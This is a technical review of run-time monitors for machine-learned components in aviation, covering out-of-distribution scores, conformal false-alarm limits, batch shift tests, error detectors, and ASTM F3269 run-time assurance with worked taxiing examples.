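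Glow converts an image *x* into a code *z* with a simple known distribution, and its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The second term measures how much the conversion stretches or squeezes space around *x*. Differences in this term don't fully explain why house numbers scored higher. The term was clearly higher for house numbers, but they still scored higher when the researchers rebuilt Glow so that it was the same for every image.

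Their remaining explanation is about variance. The two sets of images have similar average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11 to 21 per cent lower, depending on the colour channel. Around a common average x₀, the difference in expected log-likelihood is approximately

½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_new − Σ_train) ],

where each Σ is now the covariance of a set of images and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A density curves downwards near its peak, so the first factor is negative. If the new images also vary less, the second is negative as well, and the product is positive. The house numbers, as the researchers put it, sit "inside of" the other set. The approximation is crude and they worked it out in full only for the modified Glow, but it made a prediction that they could check: turning images greyer should raise their likelihood, and it did.

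This need not be a defect of the model, because a point can have high density without being a typical sample. In a normal distribution with *D* independent dimensions, the density at the centre is about e^(D/2) times the density at a typical sample, yet almost no samples fall near the centre because that region has so little volume.

The greying result is the most worrying one for aviation because fog and haze also reduce contrast, so a likelihood monitor could rate a runway in fog as more familiar than one in sunshine. Rejecting unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would help with uniform fog, but an image hazy in one part and cluttered in another could still score in the normal range. Nalisnick and colleagues warn against relying on the raw likelihood and cite other teams that got better results by training on examples of outliers or by combining several models in a different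 way.

### Turning a score into a false-alarm rate

None of these scores has a natural unit. A reconstruction error of 900 means little until engineers compare it with the errors on familiar images. A conformal p-value makes the comparison by rank. Given calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new score *s*,

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *p* is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the engineers are willing to accept.

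The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. If the new input comes from validated conditions, its score is then as likely to be the highest as the second highest or the lowest. Without ties, *p* takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with the same probability, so

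Pr(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise *p*, which makes false alarms rarer. With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the monitor alarms when fewer than ten of them are as high as the new one. The 1 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, and for any particular set of 999 the rate will typically be between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

The argument does not depend on what the score measures. It would hold even if the score were a random number, so it limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor detects anything. Glow's likelihood would meet the false-alarm limit on familiar photographs and still give the house numbers high p-values.

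Low false-alarm rates also require many calibration scores. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores, so a monitor with 999 scores can never raise an alarm at a threshold below one in a thousand. A false-alarm rate of one in a million per image requires 999,999 scores. At ten images a second, that rate still produces a false alarm every 28 hours on average. Reducing this to one every 10,000 hours would take 360 million scores.

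Counting images may also overstate how much calibration data there is. Dario and colleagues kept each runway's images together when they split their data, because pictures of one runway are so alike. Their validation set has 1,458 images from five runways. If this set were used for calibration and the score depended mainly on which runway is in view, the exchangeable units would be the runways. With five calibration runways and one new runway, the smallest p-value the data could support would be 1/6, rather than the 1/1,459 obtained by counting images.

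### A learned monitor for emergency braking

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) combined p-values with learned scores in a control system. Their main test was an emergency brake in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller braked. They trained the network on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, and used another 2,040 for calibration. During a run, the rain could rise above 20, which changed the images but not the tyres' grip. In the run they illustrate, the distance error grew from about half a metre to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

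They built two monitors. One uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a range of possible codes. The monitor draws several codes, rebuilds the image from each, and computes a p-value for each reconstruction. The other uses an encoder φ trained to map familiar images close to a fixed point *c*, and scores each image by its squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖². It computes one p-value per image and collects them over a sliding window. Both monitors then combine the p-values into a test martingale, a running measure of evidence that grows when many of the p-values are small.

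| Monitor | False alarms | Missed shifts | Average delay | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 of 108 runs | 0 of 92 runs | 18.7 images | 37 ms |
| Encoder, window of 10 images | 0 of 108 runs | 0 of 92 runs | 17.8 images | 2 ms |

These settings produced no false alarms. The autoencoder also had a second setting without false alarms, with a delay of 19.3 images. The camera took 20 images a second, so both monitors responded in under a second. With 20 reconstructions, the autoencoder needed 75 milliseconds per image on that computer, too slow to keep up with a new image every 50 milliseconds.

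The record of no false alarms covers little driving. The illustrated run without heavy rain lasted 7 seconds, and 108 runs of that length would total less than 13 minutes. With no false alarms in 13 minutes, we can conclude at 95 per cent confidence only that false alarms are at least about four minutes apart on average. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay under 25 images, and they describe no separate runs for that search.

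The conformal guarantee does not carry over to these alarms either. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the p-values in a window may not be independent, as the researchers acknowledge. Ten reconstructions of one image have a similar weakness, because whatever makes that image hard to reconstruct affects all ten. In one run without heavy rain, the evidence rose briefly because the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign badly. The researchers' p-value also omits the two 1s in the formula above, so an image that outscores all 2,040 calibration images gets a p-value of exactly zero, which would trigger a single-image alarm at any threshold. This should happen for one familiar image in 2,041, or every 102 seconds at 20 images a second.

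### Testing a batch of images

In some shifts, each image looks normal on its own. The operator who always flies at 45 metres sends the detector only familiar images, but in different proportions from the training data. A monitor can detect this with a two-sample test, which compares a batch of new inputs with a reference sample. Three kinds are common.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. For each value *v*, it takes the share of reference images with a feature value of at most *v*, and the same share for the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

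Z = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.

With a large reference sample and 20 new images, a gap above about 0.30 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 1,000 new images, a gap of 0.043 is enough.

Testing more features makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance. The Bonferroni correction tests each of the *K* features at a false-alarm rate of α/K, where α is the rate permitted overall. The chance of at least one false alarm is then no more than the sum of the separate chances, K · α/K = α, even if the features depend on each other. For 32 features and 20 images, the correction raises the required gap from 0.30 to about 0.42.

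Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. It uses a similarity function such as κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

MMD² = (average κ within the reference sample) + (average κ within the new batch) − 2 · (average κ between them).

If both samples come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the samples as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. To estimate how large it could be by chance, the analyst repeatedly pools the two samples, splits them at random and recomputes the statistic. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images.

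The third method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The classifier is trained on half of each sample and tested on the other half. If the samples have the same distribution, it should be right about half the time, so with 100 test images split evenly between the samples, 59 or more correct answers would be significant at the 5 per cent level. An engineer can also look at the images that the classifier assigns most confidently to the new batch, and may recognise the clouding lens or the difficult airport.

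### How many images detection takes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these tests in *Failing Loudly* (2018) on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Each change affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the new images. They tried several ways to reduce images to features and drew batches of between 10 and 10,000 images. They used a 5 per cent significance level and repeated everything on five random splits.

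The best features overall were the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each and a Bonferroni correction. The researchers were surprised that these separate tests did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy. The share of shifts that the best method detected depended heavily on their strength:

| Images in the batch | Time at ten images a second | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
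|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 20 | 2 seconds | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 54% | 76% | 100% |

The classifier that learns to separate the two samples needed more data. It detected 1 per cent of all the shifts with 10 images, 21 per cent with 100 and 67 per cent with 10,000. Shifts that changed only some of the new images were hard for every method to detect. When only a tenth of the new images had changed, the best method detected a quarter of the shifts with 100 images and two thirds with 10,000.

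An 80-second approach supplies 800 images at that rate, which would probably be enough to detect many of these shifts if the images were independent. But images from a single approach are correlated. Rabanser and colleagues drew their images independently and leave correlated data as an open problem.

The correlation causes false alarms as well as delay. Suppose half the training images come from mornings and half from afternoons, and one feature separates the two completely. On an ordinary afternoon flight, the gap on that feature is 0.5, which exceeds the corrected test's threshold of 0.42, so the test will raise a false alarm after 20 images. Engineers can fix this by comparing whole flights. They compute the batch statistic for each of a set of past flights in validated conditions and rank the new flight's value among them, which gives a conformal p-value with flights as the exchangeable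 units. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per flight then requires at least 99 past flights. A fleet can easily collect that many, and pooling them also reduces the influence of any one afternoon.

When data are plentiful, batch tests can detect differences that don't affect the model. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which most researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was harmless to the classifier, but a monitor that alarms on any detectable change would have reported it.

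### Results on aerial and runway images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared single-image scores with batch tests on overhead images. They trained networks to classify scenes in one collection of images, then tested them on another collection with matching classes. The shift reduced the accuracy of their ResNet18 from 98 to 84 per cent.

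The single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately. The Mahalanobis distance did best, with an AUC of 0.773, and the other five were between 0.71 and 0.74. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the images from the new collection, the Mahalanobis distance also rejected 85 per cent of the familiar ones, which is too many for use on any aircraft. It was also the slowest, at 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

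Testing images in batches worked much better. A Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap, consistently detected the shift with batches of only 16 images. Other tests needed larger batches, and the ranking of the tests varied with the network and the new collection. The detection rate counts only alarms on shifted batches, so a test that raised an alarm on every batch would also score 100 per cent. Every image in the shifted batches came from the new collection, which is the easiest case for a batch test. The collections also differ in location, sensor and season, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences the tests detected.

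Dario and colleagues tested a single-image monitor on runways. They borrowed the DLR team's four image properties and rejected any image with an extreme value on at least one, with 1 per cent as their example of a cut-off. They then corrupted 2,212 test images in five ways at three strengths. Adding the images that the monitor rejected rightly and wrongly gives its total rejection rate:

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
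|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 20% | 19% | 72% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing simple properties therefore catches heavy fog, where likelihood looks least trustworthy. But the monitor also rejected 19 per cent of the uncorrupted images, far more than four cut-offs at 1 per cent each should reject. The test images show 79 runways absent from the training data, and some are views from outside the declared approach cone, so they were not exchangeable with the images used to set the cut-offs.

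Small and medium frosted-glass blur had no visible effect on the monitor against that background of 19 per cent, but medium blur raised the share of images the runway detector got wrong from 20 to 39 per cent. Adding a fifth image property might expose this kind of blur, but someone would first have to think of that property, and the second view was meant to avoid the need for such foresight.

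## Third view: detect signs that the model is wrong

The check on image properties missed a blur that nearly doubled the runway detector's errors. In heavy fog it rejected almost every image, although the detector still got 71 per cent of them right. Engineers who hold the third view conclude from such cases that a monitor should look for errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. A wrong output can endanger a flight even when the input is ordinary, while rejecting a correct output only takes a working function away from the crew.

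The goal is therefore to detect out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs. Dario and colleagues argue that if a monitor uses the model's internal features or outputs, engineers should always evaluate it by whether the predictions it rejects are wrong.

In this view, a false alarm means rejecting a correct prediction. Engineers can limit false alarms with a conformal p-value that ranks each new score among the scores of correct predictions only. To limit the errors that the monitor accepts, they would need a representative sample of the errors the model will make in service, which developers rarely have.

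### Confidence and energy scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c. It costs almost nothing to compute, but it depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 8 give a top probability of 98.2 per cent, and so do logits of 3 and −1, although the network responded much more weakly in the second case. The energy score keeps this information:

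E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the constant *T* is usually 1. The energies in the example are −12.02 and −3.02, so the weaker response has the higher and more suspect score.

A runway detector gives each box a confidence score, which is the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the probability of the class. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) warns that this score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty. The detector that Dario and colleagues tested discarded every box with a confidence below 0.695, the cut-off that gave the best F1 score. On new runways, 13 per cent of the remaining boxes were still wrong. When a detector returns no box for a runway, there is no score to check. TaxiNet estimates a distance and an angle instead of choosing between classes, so it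 has no softmax probabilities to use as a confidence score.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble works for both kinds of output. Developers train *M* networks for the same task, from different starting values or on different resamples of the data, and use the spread of their answers as the score:

s(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖²,

where f̄(x) is the average answer. If the training images settle the answer, the networks should agree, and where the images leave it open, each network may fill the gap differently.

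Zouzou and colleagues trained two runway detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on the same images. They found no clear correlation between how well one detector's box overlapped the runway and how well the other's did. This is encouraging for ensembles, because networks that err on different images will disagree when one of them errs. But both detectors were very accurate on these images, and a shift in conditions could still mislead both. If no training picture shows the aircraft's shadow on the centreline, five networks trained on those pictures may all follow the shadow and agree.

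The other drawback is the extra computation. YOLOv5 needs about 16 billion operations per image and YOLOv6 about 45 billion, so running both takes almost four times as many operations as running YOLOv5 alone. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, which it runs repeatedly with random parts switched off, but the repeated runs also take time.

### Box abstraction

A box-abstraction monitor records the range of internal features on correct predictions. Dario and colleagues ran their detector on its training images, took the features just before the output for each detected runway, and kept only those that belonged to correct detections. They then divided the features into groups. For each group *k*, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every feature *i*, which together form a box:

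B_k = { v : min_k,i ≤ vᵢ ≤ max_k,i for every i }.

In operation, the monitor accepts a detection if its features fall inside at least one box.

The grouping keeps the boxes from covering too much empty space. If correct detections cluster around (0, 0) and (10, 10), one box around both clusters also contains (0, 10), which is close to neither. Drawing a separate box around each cluster excludes that point. The check requires storing only two numbers per feature for each group, and developers can add it without retraining the detector.

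For a single box, exchangeability also limits false alarms. The probability that a feature's value for a new correct detection exceeds the highest of *n* earlier values is at most 1/(n + 1), and the same limit applies to falling below the lowest. With *d* features, the chance of leaving the box is at most 2d/(n + 1), or 0.8 per cent for 20 features and 4,999 detections. The false-alarm rate on new runways can be much higher. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built rejected about 8 per cent of the images that the detector got right, and caught about a fifth of its errors. The monitor's boxes came from the network's training images, on which the features may vary less than on new images.

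### Consistency between frames

Errors can also show up as outputs that make no physical sense together. Dario and colleagues mention monitors that check the position and shape of a detected box, or whether an object vanishes and reappears between frames. They add that such checks need knowledge of the application.

TaxiNet's two outputs offer an example. If the aircraft moves at speed *v* along a straight taxiway with a heading error θ, its distance *y* from the centreline should change between images by

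y(t + Δt) − y(t) ≈ v · Δt · sin θ.

At 5 metres a second with a heading error of 6 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways about half a metre every second. If the network keeps reporting 6 degrees and an unchanged distance from the centreline, at least one estimate is wrong, and the monitor can detect this without the true values. However, a consistent error can go undetected. The aircraft's shadow moves with the aircraft, so a network that mistook the shadow's edge for the centreline could report a constant distance and no heading error, which satisfies the equation.

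### What a conformal guarantee covers on a runway

Zouzou and colleagues use calibration data to correct the detector's boxes instead of rejecting them. The position estimate becomes unreliable when the box contains fewer than three of the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off one end of the runway can spoil the estimate even if it covers most of the runway.

For each calibration image, they measure how far the predicted box falls short of the true one on each of the four sides. On the left side, for example, the shortfall is the predicted edge minus the true edge. They then move side *j* of every new box outwards by q_j, which is the

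⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest

of the *n* calibration shortfalls on that side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each side fails with a probability of at most α/4, so

Pr(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.3, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side. The original detectors had an average precision of 97 and 98 out of 100 by the usual overlap criterion, but only about 1 when a detection also had to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised this second figure to between 53 and 57.

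The guarantee covers only boxes that the researchers could pair with a real runway, so it does not limit how often the detector misses a runway or reports one that is not there. It is also an average over images like those in the calibration set. The failures could all come from one airport, and good results elsewhere would not protect an aircraft landing there. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on the calibration data matching the conditions of use.

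A failure rate of 30 per cent is far too high for landing, but a lower rate requires more calibration data. With n calibration images and a failure rate of α, the correction is finite only if n + 1 is at least 4/α. A rate of one in a thousand therefore requires 3,999 calibration images, and the whole test set had 2,315. The margins are computed from the calibration set, not from the image in view, so an easy image gets the same correction as a hard one and the crew gets no warning when a particular box is wrong.

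### Policies without a single right action

A policy is a model that chooses actions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) points out that many policies can be equally good and still choose different actions from the same observation. For example, an aircraft two metres off the centreline can return sharply or gently. The model scope, defined by f(x) = Ω(x), then has no clear meaning, so a monitor needs some other sign that the model is wrong.

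One candidate is disagreement about value. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning use a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. Developers can train several such networks and compute the variance of their estimates:

u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σₘ (Qₘ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))².

*Uncertainty-based Out-of-distribution Detection In Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that uncertainty estimates could separate familiar from unfamiliar samples, and that estimates from networks trained on resampled data tended to be more reliable. But the value networks only receive the current state, so their estimates are unlikely to diverge on an icy taxiway that looks normal on camera.

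A monitor that predicts the next state can detect the ice. Haider and colleagues train five networks on resampled data from normal operation. Given the present state and action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every quantity in the next state. The monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows. *OOD-RL-Bench* implements the method with the smallest error as the score:

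s = min over m, k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k)‖²,

where *m* numbers the networks and *k* the draws. The score is high only if none of the 1,000 predictions came close. The benchmark sets the threshold at the highest score among held-out normal transitions. With 9,999 independent transitions and ten steps a second, that would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Haider and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and pushing an object with a robot arm. In each run, they introduced a disturbance at a random moment and kept it on until the end. They used the policy's performance as a substitute for the missing right answer, so the monitor was supposed to raise an alarm if a disturbance made the policy perform worse and stay silent if it did not. They report that the monitor had better detection than the existing methods they compared it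 with.

Their test design has a weakness. Disturbed steps come later in a run than normal ones, so a score that merely changes with time can seem to detect the disturbance. If the start of the disturbance is uniformly distributed, a score that only counts time steps would have an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The published results show that time affects the AUCs. For disturbances of the pole task that left the reward unchanged, two simple comparison methods had AUCs of 0.27 and 0.25, whereas a score unaffected by time or the disturbance would have an AUC of 0.5.

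The recent paper *OOD-RL-Bench* controls for this by comparing each score from a disturbed run with the score at the same time step of an undisturbed run. In a simulated lunar landing, several of its eight detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime. Delayed observations remained difficult to detect, as did changes in the effects of actions, even though next-state prediction is meant to catch those changes.

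*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same matched comparison to compute a different score. The method fits two models and compares how strongly they support a transition and its reversal. For example, an aircraft slows down when it brakes, so the reversed transition, speeding up while braking, should get little support.

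### Testing whether the task is going worse

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, measure the harm directly. Their drone flies between cylindrical obstacles, guided by a network that receives a depth image. Each flight has a cost

C = max(0, 1 − d_min / d₀),

where d_min is the closest distance to an obstacle and d₀ is a safety radius, set at 500 millimetres in the main simulations and 300 in the real flights. A collision costs 1, and a flight that stays outside the radius costs nothing.

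The first step is to prove a bound on the average cost in the training distribution. The researchers choose a distribution P₀ over policies before using the final training data, adjust it to a distribution *P* on *m* training environments, and draw one policy from *P*. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost is no more than

C̄ = C_train + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

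C_train is the average cost in training, and D₂ measures how far training moved *P* from P₀. With the paper's 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, √R is at least 0.033, even if training did not move *P* at all.

The second step tests whether new flights cost more than the bound allows. If *n* independent flights have an average cost C_new above C̄, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n · (C_new − C̄)²).

At a 5 per cent significance level, the average cost has to exceed the bound by 0.39 with ten flights, but only by 0.12 with 100 flights.

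This test rarely flags changes that do no harm. In one simulated setting, four randomly placed obstacles left the expected cost almost unchanged. A monitor based on maximum softmax probability flagged every batch of ten environments as shifted, and one based on the largest logit flagged 98.6 per cent. The cost-based tests flagged 0.1 per cent. Low confidence was therefore a poor sign of failure in this setting, although the softmax score is supposed to indicate when a model is wrong.

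In real flights, a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres a second. The depth images could not show the wind, so no monitor of the policy's outputs alone could have detected it. Ten flights at full wind were enough for the cost-based tests to raise an alarm. But when the researchers narrowed the gaps between the obstacles, ten flights gave a p-value bound of 0.19, which was too high for an alarm.

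The main drawback is that the drone has to come close to obstacles before the monitor can respond. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting costs as future work, but a predicted cost could be wrong for the same reason as the policy. The flights also have to be independent, and ten flights on one windy afternoon are not, because they share the same weather. The method suits a fleet better than a single landing approach. An airline using TaxiNet could measure each aircraft's distance from the centreline with a separate positioning system, convert it to a cost and pool the costs across flights.

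### The F-15's neural controller

In the 2000s, NASA had to decide how far to trust a neural network on its F-15 research aircraft. The network added corrections to the flight controls after a failure, such as a jammed control surface. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, it flew in 2006 and learned in real time while the flight control system simulated failures.

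Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe a monitor that puts an error bar around the network's output. It treats the network's weights as uncertain. One version of the network computes its correction as U = WᵀB, a sum of functions *B* of the inputs with weights *W*. If Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the weights given the data so far, the variance of the correction is

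Var(U) = BᵀΣ_W B,

plus any noise. With normally distributed errors, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side.

In simulation, the interval became much wider when a control surface jammed, and the confidence was very low in a case close to the limit of stability. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of a canard, a small surface ahead of the wing. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened when it happened and narrowed again as the network adapted. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, they planned to give this information to the pilot.

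These simulations show that the interval responds to damage and learning, but not how often it contained the right correction. Disconnecting this network because its interval is wide would also be awkward, since the network has the least data just after a failure, when the aircraft most needs its corrections.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a "floating limiter" that checked how the network's commands changed over time. Commands could change quickly inside a window that slowly followed them. If they kept moving in one direction and reached the edge of the window, the limiter held them there and the network stopped learning. After another 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls. The safety monitors that could disconnect the network during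 flight tests did not use the interval.

The team simulated a network that suddenly commanded full pitch-up. A limit on acceleration disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. It also raised false alarms, and in a few simulated cases it disconnected the network almost as soon as it engaged.

### When the signal fails with the model

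The floating limiter needed no confidence estimate from the network, but most monitors in this group rely on the network they are checking, which is the main objection to them. A monitor that computes its score from internal features h(x) gives the same score to any two images with the same features, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Training tends to make a network discard differences that did not matter in the training images, but those differences may matter after a shift.

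The runway experiment suggests this is a practical problem. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the box-abstraction monitor caught only about 6 per cent of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the model is affected by whatever disturbs the model. They recommend rejecting clearly corrupted images first and using internal signals for the rest. This helps with noise but brings back the false alarms of the second view.

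The objection is weaker when a monitor compares the model's output with an independent measurement. A next-state predictor uses the next sensor reading, the taxiing check can take its speed from satellite navigation, and the drone's cost depends on a measured distance. Collecting this evidence takes anywhere from one control step for the predictor to many flights for the cost. If a detector misses a person on a landing pad, there may be no measurement that contradicts it until the aircraft is too low to avoid the person.

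## Fourth view: bound what the aircraft may do

A learned model's wrong answer causes harm only if the aircraft acts on it and reaches a dangerous state. Supporters of run-time assurance therefore propose monitoring the aircraft instead of trusting the model. If the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, the monitor hands control to a simpler function that engineers have already verified. The monitor needs no training data and no explanation of the model's error, so it can respond the same way whether the error came from a shadow on the taxiway, a dirty lens or a programming mistake.

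The US Air Force already has such a system on its F-16s. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot is the untrusted component here, because a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

This approach also makes updates easier, because a monitor that watches only the aircraft's path can stay as it is when developers retrain the model.

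### The architecture of ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International describes the approach in F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has five main components:

- The complex function is the unproven part, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks sensor data for impossible values and for disagreements between sensors.
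- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both with a threshold.
- The recovery function is a verified alternative, such as braking to a stop.
- The switch passes on the output of either the complex function or the recovery function, never both.

Engineers have to verify every component except the complex function. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, the verified components need the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. If a steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need the highest level.

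The standard divides the aircraft's possible states into regions. The outer limits are the "predefined bounds", and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses them. The monitor's threshold lies inside these bounds. The complex function controls the aircraft within the threshold, and the recovery function takes over between the threshold and the bounds.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the design to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which used a simple controller to protect a high-performance one. They consider a 2015 study by John Schierman's team the seminal work on applying it to adaptive flight control. The team's design allowed for several recovery functions and for separate protection of control, guidance and mission planning.

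### Where to put the threshold

The margin has to be wide enough for the recovery function to work. Let h(x) be the distance between the aircraft's state *x* and the nearest limit, negative if the aircraft has crossed it, and let φ(t, x) be the state after *t* seconds of recovery. The state *x* is recoverable if

h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T,

and if the aircraft is by then in a state that the recovery function can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still.

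Computing every recoverable state in advance becomes impractical when the aircraft's state has many variables. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an onboard simulation of the recovery manoeuvre, starting from the aircraft's current state, to check whether the manoeuvre stays within the limits.

Sensing, computing and switching together take τ seconds, during which the untrusted model is still in control. The monitor therefore has to act as soon as the model could bring the aircraft to an unrecoverable state within that time, rather than wait for the last recoverable state. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

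### A taxiing example

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots, or 12.9 metres a second, on a wet runway in poor visibility. Suppose it must stay within 6 metres of the centreline, its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second, and the total delay is one second. The recovery function brakes in a straight line. With speed *v*, heading error θ and deceleration *a*, the monitor must switch before the aircraft is farther from the centreline than

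y_switch = 6 − v · τ · sin θ − (v² / 2a) · sin θ.

| Speed | Heading error | Drift during delay | Drift while braking | Latest switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 m/s | 5° | 1.1 m | 3.6 m | 1.3 m from centreline |
| 12.9 m/s | 10° | 2.2 m | 7.2 m | none |
| 5 m/s | 5° | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 5.0 m from centreline |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 4.0 m from centreline |

In the first case, the aircraft would take 5.4 seconds to drift from the centreline to the limit, but the monitor has to switch after 1.1 seconds. The threshold of 1.3 metres is stricter than Boeing's requirement of 1.5 metres, so the monitor could stop an aircraft that is taxiing acceptably. Slowing to 5 metres a second solves this problem.

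The formula also assumes that the heading stays the same during the delay. If the network turned the nose another 3 degrees in that second, an aircraft that started on the centreline would end up 7.2 metres from it. At 25 knots, the monitor would therefore have to act before the heading error reached 5 degrees.

### Tests on taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration with TaxiNet. Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline without using the neural network. One added up velocity measurements from satellite navigation, another looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third used accelerations from inertial sensors. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence. It then ordered normal taxiing, a lower speed or a stop, depending on the aircraft's position and where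 it was predicted to come to rest. Slowing down first shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate.

The team deliberately used badly trained networks, running one trained only on morning images at 4 pm and another trained only on afternoon images at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rates of false or missed alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

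*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes later work by NASA and Boeing on a similar taxiing network. The monitor, R2U2, uses rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals change over time. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) suggests tolerating out-of-range outputs that last less than two seconds, provided no more than three occur in 20 seconds.

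Rules like these keep a single bad image from stopping the aircraft, but the aircraft can drift sideways during the waiting time. At 5 metres a second, the speed limit in He and Schumann's example, ten seconds at a 10-degree heading error moves the aircraft 8.7 metres sideways. If the aircraft began near the centreline, it would stay within the 40-foot (12.2-metre) limit that they use to illustrate a safety envelope, but not within the 6 metres in the example above.

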